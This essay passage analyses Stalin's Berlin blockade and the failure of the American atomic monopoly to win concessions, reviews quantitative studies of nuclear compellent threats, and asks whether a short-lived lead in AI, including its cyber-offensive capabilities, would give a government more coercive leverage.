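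Smirnov was largely right about where the policy was going. The plan needed German industry, and German participation required some kind of German government. The United States and Britain had already merged their zones. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948, Germany and Austria, Volume II* (1973), they opened a conference in London on 23 February 1948, where they and the French worked out terms for joining all three western zones. The conference's recommendations of 1 June proposed a western German state with modest outside controls and close economic ties to Western Europe.

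The University of Birmingham's *Cold War History* argues that such American actions provoked the blockade, while the chapter on the Soviet Union versus the United States calls American policy in Germany largely defensive. These descriptions are compatible because, to keep Soviet influence out of western Germany, Washington had to end the Soviet Union's say in how the Allies governed it.

Moscow increased the pressure in steps. On 20 March 1948 Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the Soviet commander in Germany, walked out of the Allied Control Council, through which the four powers governed the country. In *Blockaded Victors*, a set of essays from three Berlin museums, Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues think he meant to force the Western powers back to joint control, but the council never met again. Six days later Wilhelm Pieck, a leader of the Socialist Unity Party, told Stalin that his party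 would be happy to see the Allies out of Berlin. According to the Soviet *Record of a conversation between I. V. Stalin and the Leaders* (1948), Stalin suggested a joint effort and added, "maybe we'll force [them] out."

The Western powers had left themselves vulnerable to a blockade, because Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone and no agreement guaranteed their right to reach it by land. Harrington, in *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*, an official history of the airlift, explains that the planners of 1944 had expected the zones to last a few months and the four armies to move freely among them. In June 1945 Truman proposed free access for Allied forces, but Stalin's reply did not mention it. However, the four powers did agree on fixed corridors for air traffic.

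On 1 April 1948 Soviet officers began to demand inspections of Western military trains. The Americans flew in supplies for their garrison, and the Soviet side eased the restrictions after less than two weeks. The Soviet administration in Germany nevertheless told Moscow that the measures had dealt "a strong blow" to American and British prestige.

On 18 June General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, told the Soviet authorities that the western zones would get a new currency. The Soviet authorities already suspected that people were bringing in large amounts of western money to weaken the eastern economy. They stopped road traffic to Berlin on 19 June and rail and river traffic on 24 June.

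### What Stalin hoped to get

Western officials disagreed at first about the blockade's purpose. In July, Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet Union mainly wanted to end Berlin's role as a center of Western influence, while the CIA (1948) gave more weight to a Soviet desire for concessions over western Germany.

Smith soon moved toward the CIA's view. He and his British and French colleagues met Stalin on 2 August. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1948) described Stalin and Molotov as "literally dripping with sweet reasonableness" and anxious to settle. Their two main concerns were Berlin's currency and the planned western German government.

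On 23 August Stalin accepted much of a draft agreement on currency and transport. He then asked for a public statement that the powers had put off any decision on a western German government until the next Council of Foreign Ministers. The ambassadors told him their governments would probably refuse. Smith reported that the London decisions were "the vital question" for the Soviet leaders.

Stalin stood to gain from the blockade whether the Western powers stayed in Berlin or left. To stay, they might have to bargain over the whole of Germany. If they left, he could absorb the city and secure the eastern zone. Just before the blockade, Molotov said that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war.

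The blockade was therefore an attempt at compellence by the side without the bomb. Moscow had far more troops in the area, and it could start the punishment at once and sustain it, as Schelling recommends. But it was asking three governments to abandon a plan they had just announced, under pressure that everyone could see. Those governments had good reason to expect more demands if they gave way.

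### Sixty bombers without atomic bombs

On 28 June Truman met advisers who doubted that anyone could supply Berlin by air and favored leaving. He told them, "We are staying. Period." According to Müller-Toovey and colleagues, he also decided that day to send B-29 bombers to Britain. Washington announced on 15 July that sixty would go, and they arrived by the end of the month. The press described the flight as a training mission, but *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that many people took it as a show of resolve, since B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

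None of the sixty B-29s could carry an atomic bomb, and no atomic bombs went with them. Müller-Toovey and colleagues call the aircraft "nuclear-capable", but Dingman and *The Soviet Union versus the United States* both disagree. The Air Force then had only about thirty B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs, which supports the latter two. American officials also made little effort to use the deployment as pressure, and attached no demand or deadline to it.

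Soviet leaders had begun preparing for an atomic attack before Washington made its announcement. On 9 June, two weeks before the full blockade, their embassy formally protested about a *Newsweek* article that quoted General George Kenney, then head of Strategic Air Command, and described a plan to destroy Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities with atomic bombs. On 30 June the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved new antiaircraft forces, mainly for Moscow. Victor Gobarev, a historian who has worked in the Russian archives, thinks the likely reason was fear of an American atomic attack if the crisis got worse.

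Moscow already thought an American atomic attack was unlikely in peacetime and likely if a war began. Sending sixty ordinary bombers changed neither judgment, and Soviet spies may well have reported that the bombers were ordinary. In the model, the deployment left p roughly unchanged.

### A blockade with gaps

Soviet forces could have done much more to cut off Berlin. They left the air corridors open, and Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the flights. They did not jam Western radar, though jamming might have crippled the airlift without any shooting. They sometimes shone searchlights at pilots or announced gunnery practice in the corridors, but General William Tunner, who ran the airlift, dismissed most of this as "silly and childish stunts". In September Soviet bombers flew mock raids on the city. The only collision between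 Soviet and Western aircraft happened on 5 April, before the full blockade, when a Soviet fighter hit a British airliner and killed everyone aboard both planes.

The blockade on the ground had gaps too. It was aimed mostly at freight from the west, and Müller-Toovey and colleagues give figures for what still came in from the east:

- About 200,000 Berliners crossed the sector borders every day, often carrying food or other goods.
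- From July to October, West Berliners illegally brought in an estimated 73,000 tons of food from the surrounding countryside, or about 600 tons a day. The airlift was carrying about 3,000 tons of all goods a day in July.
- The police did not check private vehicles until October 1948 or put up effective road barriers until February 1949.

The Soviet authorities also offered rations in East Berlin to anyone from the western sectors who registered for them. Only about 100,000 people accepted, mostly in the winter. An American intelligence office wrote in October that east-west trade still met most of the western sectors' needs. This claim is hard to reconcile with the airlift's tonnage, but the trade was clearly large.

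Soviet restraint explains only part of why the blockade was incomplete. Factories in East Berlin depended on suppliers in the west, so a complete blockade would have hurt the Soviet zone, and the police could not have sealed every street. The lack of military preparation is better evidence of restraint. Gobarev found that the Soviet army in Germany was not ready to attack Western forces at short notice because nobody had given it that task.

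Stalin also gave up when he could have escalated. Early in 1949 he stopped insisting that the eastern mark be Berlin's only currency. Soviet and American diplomats at the United Nations then met eight times between 15 February and 3 May. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May in return for another meeting of the Council of Foreign Ministers, which opened in Paris on 23 May. That day, the western zones proclaimed the Federal Republic of Germany, the state Stalin had been trying to prevent.

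### Whether the bomb kept the blockade limited

On one reading, the monopoly failed to deter Stalin. A state that fears an opponent's atomic bombs and will soon have its own should put off a confrontation until it has them, but Stalin blockaded Berlin before the Soviet Union had any. According to Müller-Toovey and colleagues, Americans had believed that the monopoly would let them win any conflict by political means, and the blockade was the first real challenge to that belief.

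This is right about the blockade itself. But waiting would have hurt Stalin, because the western German state would exist by the time he had a bomb. The historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov argue that the monopoly made the division of Germany a more damaging defeat for him. If so, the monopoly raised V as well as D and gave him another reason to take the risk.

In the blockade chapter of *Tempting Fate*, Avey accepts that the monopoly did not prevent the blockade but argues that it helped keep the blockade limited. This fits his view that a non-nuclear state with a strong army has to be especially careful. The Soviet Union chose an isolated city, tested Western reactions for months and took no Western territory, so the Americans would have had to start any fighting. Bernard Brodie had expected a monopoly to dissuade an opponent from war, and the Soviet Union did avoid war.

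Avey admits that he has no Soviet document linking the bomb to a decision in this crisis. He relies on what Soviet leaders said about atomic weapons in general and on how well their behavior fits his theory. The decision of 30 June is the closest to such evidence, but it shows only that Soviet leaders were preparing for an atomic attack, and Gobarev infers its link to Berlin. Müller-Toovey and colleagues expect the relevant Moscow archives to stay closed for the foreseeable future.

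Stalin also had a simpler reason to leave the airlift alone at first, since he could expect it to fail without an attack. Soviet observers counted every flight, calculated how much food the city needed and concluded that the airlift would collapse by winter at the latest. But this explains only about the first six months. From January 1949 the airlift was delivering more than the city's minimum, and Soviet forces still did not attack it. Fear of war explains their restraint in that period much better.

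It is harder to say whether Stalin feared atomic war specifically or any war with the United States. Suppose that a blockade alone would gain Moscow 30 points and carry a 1 percent chance of war, and that also attacking the airlift would raise the gain to 90 points and the chance of war to 10 percent. The table subtracts the expected cost of war from each gain. All the numbers are invented.

| Cost of a war to Moscow | Blockade only | Blockade and attacks on the airlift | Better choice |
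| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 26 | 50 | Attack the airlift |
| 700 | 23 | 20 | Blockade only |
| 1,000 | 20 | −10 | Blockade only |

Moscow blockades the city in every row of the table, even when it would lose 1,000 in a war, so the blockade does not show that it ignored the bomb. Suppose Moscow would lose 1,000 in an atomic war. If it would lose 400 in a conventional war, the bomb is the reason it leaves the airlift alone. If it would lose 700 in a conventional war, it would leave the airlift alone with or without the bomb.

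The military balance lends some support to Avey's side of the argument. Stalin's army was so strong in Europe that the start of a conventional war should not have frightened him much. But he would then have faced a long war against a richer country, only a few years after the Second World War. The bomb probably added to his caution, but the documents do not show by how much.

Soviet forces restrained the Americans too, and each side was afraid to fire first. The Western powers decided in June not to send ground troops to break the blockade, because the Soviet Union was much stronger on land.

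### What the airlift achieved

Without an airlift, the Western powers would have had to leave Berlin, make concessions or force the roads open. To stay on their own terms, they needed Moscow to lift the blockade. Once they could supply the city by air, they only needed Moscow not to shoot down unarmed transport planes. The airlift turned a problem of compellence into one of deterrence, which is usually easier. Sebastian Cox, a Royal Air Force historian, notes that unless the airlift failed on its own, the Soviet Union could stop it only by an act of war.

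In July 1948 few people expected the airlift to work. It was carrying 3,000 tons a day, well short of the roughly 5,000 the city needed. On 22 July the National Security Council decided to add more C-54 four-engine transports, according to the State Department's *Record of Teletype Conference Between the Department of State and the Embassy* (1948). Two days later, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (1948) reported that Bevin already thought time was on the West's side and that the airlift would wear the Soviets down. From January 1949 deliveries stayed between 5,500 and 8,000 tons a day.

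Harrington puts the airlift's total by the end of September 1949 at about 2,326,500 tons in 278,100 flights, or a little over eight tons per flight. On the busiest day, 16 April 1949, a plane landed every 62 seconds. He also points out that Moscow had made the airlift easier by insisting in 1944 on dividing Berlin into separate sectors, when the Western powers wanted to run the whole city jointly. Under joint rule, Soviet officials could have interfered with supplies after they landed.

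The airlift brought the United States gains that its atomic monopoly had not. At the Paris meeting, the Soviet Union accepted an obligation to keep rail, water and road traffic to Berlin running normally, which gave the Western powers a firmer claim to land access than before the blockade. Many West Berliners came to see the Western occupying armies as protectors. The creation of a western German state went ahead on schedule, and in April 1949 the United States and its allies founded NATO.

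The bomb may still have helped. Stalin could stop the airlift only by attacking the planes, and he accepted defeat because an attack risked war. If Avey is right, the American stockpile was part of the reason he found that risk unacceptable. But it had this effect without a threat from Washington, and the sixty bombers in Britain probably contributed very little.

### The lesson carried into 1950

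Dingman finds that in the summer of 1948, American officials doubted the B-29 bombers were doing much to settle the crisis. As their memory of the details faded, they began to believe that the mixture of resolve and restraint had worked, and that atomic weapons could be useful without an open threat or a war. This was a common assumption in Washington by June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea.

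On 8 July 1950, with American troops retreating in Korea, the Air Force ordered LeMay to send B-29s to Britain again. This time the planes could carry atomic bombs, and LeMay proposed that they take complete weapons except for the fissile cores. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, suspected another show of strength aimed at Moscow, like the one in 1948, and thought that would be wrong. His cabinet agreed on condition that the two governments make the move look routine. Truman approved the move on 11 July but kept the cores in the United States.

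At the end of the month he sent ten more atomic-capable bombers to Guam, and someone, probably Secretary of State Dean Acheson, told the *New York Times*. Dingman could not establish that Chinese or Soviet leaders noticed the signal, and he found no evidence that it changed their plans. In August China began preparing troops in its northeast for action in Korea.

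## What later nuclear threats show about coercion

States without nuclear weapons went on defying states that had them long after 1949. Avey cites a list of conflicts from 1945 to 2010 that includes sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states and nineteen between non-nuclear states. Political scientists have also compared threats made by nuclear and non-nuclear states to see whether the bomb makes a demand more likely to succeed. The fullest comparison suggests that it does not, which would make the American failures of 1945–1949 fairly ordinary. Critics reply that such data may leave out the bomb's biggest successes.

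### Two hundred threats

The main evidence is Sechser's collection of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. States sometimes threatened a target together, so the 210 threats make 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser counted threats of force, whether made in words or through military maneuvers, if they demanded a material change. He left out implied demands, threats against rebel groups, and threats between countries already at war.

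*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), used this collection to compare success rates. It counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. By this rule, the 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait failed, although the United States and its allies later drove the Iraqi army out.

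| Comparison | Success rate with the bomb | Success rate of the comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
| The same, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Challengers with a nuclear monopoly over the target, and all other challengers | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers facing non-nuclear targets, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that controls for factors such as the conventional military balance, past conflict between the two states, the type of issue and any show of force. In that model, the twelve-point gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could easily be due to chance. So Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude only that the bomb does not help with compellence, not that it hurts.

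In their lists of individual threats, the 16 percent for a monopoly is seven successes in forty-four attempts. If those attempts were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 29 percent, which leaves little room for a large advantage. But three of the seven successes come from one joint demand by France, Britain and the United States in 1994 that the Bosnian Serbs pull their heavy artillery back from Sarajevo. Those three are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

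Neither list includes an American threat against the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949. The earliest American entry is a 1961 demand for elections in the Dominican Republic. Byrnes's demands over Romania and Iran do not qualify because he did not threaten force. The study can therefore show how nuclear states' threats usually turned out, but it provides no direct evidence about the American monopoly.

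Some of the gap may also have little to do with nuclear weapons. In Sechser's data, challengers that outspent their targets on the military won full compliance 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. Targets may have more reason to fear a second demand (R in the simple model) from a strong state. Or weak states may make threats only when they are fairly sure of success.

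### Seizing and punishing

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a target gains little by fighting for disputed territory if the challenger could simply take it. Nuclear weapons, however, cannot occupy territory, and using them may ruin the thing in dispute. The challenger could threaten to destroy something else, such as the target's capital, but carrying out that threat might bring sanctions, isolation and new hostile alliances, and encourage other countries to build bombs. Targets doubt that a challenger would accept these consequences, because it has already put up with the existing situation and can usually continue to do so.

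All of this applies to Poland and Romania. The Red Army held them, punishing Moscow would have put Western Europe at risk, and the United States could tolerate a Soviet refusal.

Schelling thought a state could get around the credibility problem through brinkmanship, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) define as the manipulation of nuclear risk. A government can raise the chance of a nuclear war starting by accident without promising to start one. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders hate giving up control and seldom try this. They find that nuclear challengers made some show of force in 78 percent of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74 percent. This is rather indirect evidence about brinkmanship, since ordinary troop movements also count as a show of force.

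### The case for nuclear superiority

Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He built his theory on brinkmanship, arguing that a state with the larger arsenal should be willing to run greater risks in a crisis because it can hurt its opponent more in a nuclear war. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, examines fifty-two pairs of states in nuclear crises and finds that the states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely as their opponents to achieve their basic goals.

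This is a very large effect, but the sample is small. Downes and Glaser (2024) note in *Compelling with the Bomb* that the fifty-two pairs come from only twenty crises, and that both sides had nuclear weapons in all of them. Kroenig's result therefore provides little direct evidence about a monopoly. An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal is more relevant because it covers seventy-nine pairs in thirty-six crises involving at least one nuclear state. They found that states with a monopoly were more likely to prevail, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had the bomb.

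The main reason for the disagreement is that Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, used a general list of international crises, most of which involve no compellent threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an estimate that about 85 percent of these crises involve no coercive threat. In one, in the Congo in 1964, Belgian paratroopers used American transport planes to rescue hostages from rebels. The list records an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the rescue, even though Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow.

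The list also counts goals that a state achieved by fighting. By Beardsley and Asal's definition, a state prevails if it wins concessions or if its opponent drops its own demands. The Berlin blockade would then look like a success for the United States, which held the monopoly but was only defending its position there. Kroenig's results and Beardsley and Asal's are therefore consistent with nuclear superiority helping a state keep what it has without helping it take anything new.

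*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that different crises follow different logics, so the results depend on which crises researchers include and how they code them. Downes and Glaser found that only 12 percent of the cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat, compared with 17 percent in Kroenig's and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's.

### Concessions that leave no record

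A more basic objection to Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is that a frightened target may give in before anyone threatens it. The data would then include only the stubborn targets. The table shows how this could mislead, using invented numbers chosen to reproduce the 20 and 32 percent.

| | Nuclear state | Non-nuclear state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Target yields before any threat | 40 | 10 |
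| Disputes that lead to a threat | 60 | 90 |
| Target yields to the threat | 12 | 29 |
| Success rate in the data | 20% | 32% |
| Share of all disputes won | 52% | 39% |

If opponents concede to a nuclear state before it makes a threat, the state wins more disputes but looks less successful in data that count only explicit threats. Bulgaria's postponement of its election in August 1945 may be an example of such a concession. If the bomb prompted it, as Alperovitz believed, those data would still omit it.

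Beardsley raised a related problem in *Roundtable XI-15*, a review of the book (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020). A state that becomes stronger is likely to demand more. Suppose that a weak state asks for 10 and a strong one for 30, and each gets its way half the time. The strong state gains three times as much with the same success rate. If Bernstein is right that the bomb made Washington more demanding over Eastern Europe, those larger demands may have worsened the American record.

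Sechser and Fuhrmann answered with several checks:

- Nuclear challengers did not generally demand more. About 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for non-nuclear challengers.
- Nuclear challengers had no advantage in either high-stakes or low-stakes disputes.
- A model that estimated both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success gave similar results.
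- In some disputes a country acquired nuclear weapons partway through. The dispute was already on record, so any concessions that followed would have been visible.

They admit that no single check settles the matter. The comparison of stakes is crude because it classes demands for a border village and for a whole province alike as territorial, so it doesn't fully answer Beardsley's point about larger demands. Disputes in which a country acquired the bomb partway through are a better test for hidden concessions. Some of the failures are also hard to blame on excessive demands. North Korea in 1968, Cambodia in 1975 and Iran in 1979 all refused to release American captives, though releasing them would have done little harm to their security.

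Downes and Glaser doubt that hidden concessions are common, because a target can usually wait until a threat is made before giving in, and a concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat would be hard to miss. Their argument is persuasive for a large concession like a withdrawal from Poland, but less so for a smaller one like a delayed election in Bulgaria.

Beardsley also suggested that states might build bombs because they are ambitious or have done badly at coercion, which would lower the success rate of nuclear states. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that China and North Korea seem to have wanted the bomb mainly because they feared nuclear blackmail, and that the other cases don't fit his suggestion well either. They agreed that the idea needs more research. His remaining criticism, which is harder to answer, is that when standard statistical tests fail to find an effect, that does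 not prove there is none.

### How few the cases are

Dan Reiter, another of the reviewers, pointed out that there have been very few overt nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann's book examines nineteen possible cases. They replied that their evidence also includes hundreds of other threats and territorial disputes, and that theories of nuclear coercion usually claim that merely having the bomb helps. That makes their comparison a fair test of possession, but not of explicit nuclear ultimatums like the one Churchill proposed. (Nina Tannenwald's review gives nuclear states a success rate of just under 5 percent, but she divides their ten successes by all 210 threats, most of which other states made.)

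With only ten successes, the coding of each case matters. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a successful American threat because the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Beardsley notes that one could just as well call Moscow the challenger, because the United States withdrew its own missiles from Turkey and gave assurances to Cuba's government.

The lack of a nuclear advantage depends little on how success is defined. Sechser and Fuhrmann still found none when they counted a threat as successful if the target met any of the demands and suffered fewer than 100 deaths. Sechser had earlier counted full compliance as a success even when it followed the use of force, as with the Soviet threat to Czechoslovakia in 1968. That definition raises the overall success rate to 41 percent, but threats from nuclear states against non-nuclear ones still succeeded only 18 percent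 of the time, compared with 46 percent for all other threats.

Reiter thought nuclear coercion might work under narrow conditions, and Sechser and Fuhrmann name three in their reply: the challenger has weak conventional forces, its survival is at stake, or leaders no longer expect a backlash against nuclear use. The United States of 1945–1949 partly met these conditions. Its army in Europe was far weaker than the Soviet one, and it had recently used two atomic bombs without becoming an outcast, but its survival did not depend on the fate of Romania or Poland.

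Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have neglected how states choose their disputes. In their 2024 draft, they count only demands backed by an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and find just ten since 1945. They distinguish selection cases, in which the target knew a nuclear threat was possible and chose to resist anyway, from surprise cases, in which it did not expect one.

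| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Type | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
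| 1969, June | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969, August | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for foreign troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–2002 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | Selection | No |

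Three of the ten threats succeeded, which is close to the 32 percent success rate for non-nuclear challengers in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, though the two studies define success differently. The rate depends heavily on how individual cases are judged. Sechser and Fuhrmann count Britain and France's withdrawal from Suez as a success, but Downes and Glaser think the two countries very likely left for other reasons. Counting Suez would raise the rate from 30 to 40 percent, while attributing Japan's surrender to the Soviet attack instead of the bomb would lower it to 20 percent.

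The Berlin blockade is not on this list because Downes and Glaser classify the American signals of 1948 as deterrence. Only two of the ten threats were aimed solely at countries without nuclear weapons, and they consider the one against Egypt so vague that it barely qualifies. The other, against Japan, helped end a war that the United States was already winning. An atomic bomb had just destroyed a Japanese city, so Truman's warning of further attacks was highly believable, and Japan could do little to retaliate.

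Stalin was in a different position by September 1945 because he had already known about the bomb when he decided to hold Romania. On Downes and Glaser's reasoning, another reminder of it would have told him little. Only a sign that Washington cared more about Romania than he had assumed might have changed his mind, and Byrnes's remarks to Molotov suggested the opposite.

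## Would a temporary AI monopoly give more leverage?

A government with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would face much the same problem as Truman's did. In the simple model, its rival would give in only if p × D exceeded V + R. Most writers imagine the United States as the leader and China as the rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, argues that the world is already entering a period like the one between August 1945 and August 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect.

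Some of the parallels are close. China is working to catch up, as the Soviet Union did, and like Stalin it has reason to seem unworried, because visible alarm would encourage the United States to ask for more concessions. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an October 2026 report in a state newspaper, put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. The figure may be accurate, but a state newspaper would have wanted to print it whether or not Chinese leaders were afraid.

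The likely leader is also unsure how to use its advantage. Byrnes expected the bomb to help him but had no plan for using it. According to Ferguson, the American AI company Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and says this would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. A government would still have to decide what to demand with that lead. For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security experts. None felt able to predict how AI would change security, and none claimed to know the best course of action.

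| Quantity | 1945–1949 | A temporary AI monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, the threat's credibility | Low in disputes short of war, since an attack would have put Western Europe at risk | Possibly high for small attacks, very low for any that risk nuclear retaliation |
| D, the damage from refusing | Perhaps millions of deaths, but slow to arrive | Disputed, from brief disruption to the loss of military communications |
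| V, the value of what the rival gives up | Very high in Poland and Germany, lower in Iran | Depends on the demand, and very high if the rival must give up its own AI |
| R, the cost of later demands | High in Stalin's eyes | High if the lead lasts, lower if the rival expects to catch up soon |
| Time | About 49 months | A gap of 4 to 14 months since 2023 |

### How long the lead lasts

American leads in AI have been much shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

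If the atomic monopoly had lasted only seven months, it would have ended in mid-February 1946, before the Soviet deadline for leaving Iran and four months before Baruch presented his plan. But a seven-month lead in AI could last longer than seven months, because the leader keeps improving and can gain a new advantage as it loses the old one.

The value of a seven-month lead also depends on how fast the field is moving. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old rate, longer than the atomic monopoly lasted.

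The size of the lead also varies by task. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building web pages). The next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found a large gap in offensive hacking.

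The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

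So China had caught up in web design but remained well behind in hacking, which is more useful for coercion. Even in hacking, the gap is fairly short. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported an earlier UK AISI finding that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Still, a few months can separate a model that turns none of 41 flaws into full attacks from one that manages 20.

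American companies also lose some of their lead by selling access to their models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, so a Chinese developer can learn from an American model by asking it questions, without the spies Stalin needed to get the design of the plutonium bomb. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. An unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

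New American restrictions may widen the gap again. By late November 2026, limits on the use of overseas data centers and tighter blocks on distillation were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected to take twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated that the gap could reach nine months. Even if a six-month delay were added to the average seven-month gap, the total of thirteen months would be about a quarter of the length of the atomic monopoly.

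### Attacks too small to start a war

Truman could not use an atomic bomb in small amounts, but a government with much better AI than its rivals could choose among many smaller harms. Ferguson describes how Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used for firewalls. It also linked several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The owner of such a model could disrupt a rival's ports or banks for a day, or cut off the rival's access to AI services, and then increase the pressure every week.

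Carrying out such a threat would do the leader fairly little harm, so p could be high. It would be more like Truman's decision to stop de Gaulle's supplies than an atomic attack. But the damage would have to build up faster than the rival could repair it.

Suppose a cyberattack does 20 points of damage a week, the rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the attack will continue, and V + R is 50. If the rival can repair nothing, four weeks of attacks would do 80 points of damage. The expected loss is then 64, which is more than 50, so the rival gives in. If its engineers halve the damage each week, the total can never go above 40 and the expected loss stays below 32, so the rival refuses.

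How this would turn out is uncertain. Anthropic gave more than fifty large organizations access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their systems. But defenders have to find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. Ferguson expects attackers to have the advantage in the short run and perhaps defenders later.

Secret flaws in a rival's systems are also hard to use as threats. To be believed, the leader has to show what it can do, and this helps the rival fix its systems. The atomic bomb didn't have this problem, because Hiroshima proved that it worked and the proof did not help the Soviet Union protect its cities.

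Deniability is of limited help. A leader could reduce the risk of retaliation by hiding its role from the public, but to concede, the rival has to know who is attacking it and what would make the attack stop.

AI might also weaken a rival's defenses, which the bomb could do only by destroying them. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers whether one country might be able to fix every vulnerability in its own systems while disabling a rival's military communications and sensors. He does not know whether this is realistic, but thinks it could greatly help the country's conventional forces, at least for a while. A country that could seize what it demanded would have an advantage that Sechser and Fuhrmann found nuclear threats lack.

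### What the rival would have to give up

Demanding that China abandon its most advanced AI projects would be like asking Stalin to give up his bomb program. A demonstration that raised D would also raise V, as Hiroshima did for Stalin, because the more AI could do, the more a rival would lose by going without it.

A narrower demand would lower V, but the rival would still have to consider R. AI is useful in almost any dispute, so a leader that had used it to win one concession could easily demand another. The leader's promise to stop would be hard to believe if its lead was growing.

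A short lead makes it easier for the rival to avoid making concessions by stalling. The talks on the Baruch Plan lasted almost two years. A government that expected to catch up in seven months could ask for clarifications, send the matter to a committee and wait. It could also agree and then break its word once it had caught up. So the leader would need to demand something the rival could do quickly and could not easily reverse, such as handing over equipment. Such demands usually have a high V.

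### A lead the government may not control

A rival may not know how far ahead the leader is. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles in paper filters, and some American officials still refused to believe it had happened. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, is unlikely to produce comparable evidence. Both sides might be unsure exactly when one of them had built it. A rival would see no reason to yield if it underestimated the lead, and might panic if it overestimated it.

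Private companies also own the leading American models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. In 1948 Truman settled who would hold the atomic bombs in one meeting with his own officials. The Pentagon, by contrast, got into a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model Claude in operations against Iran. A rival that followed the dispute might reasonably doubt that Washington could use the best models however it liked, which would lower p.

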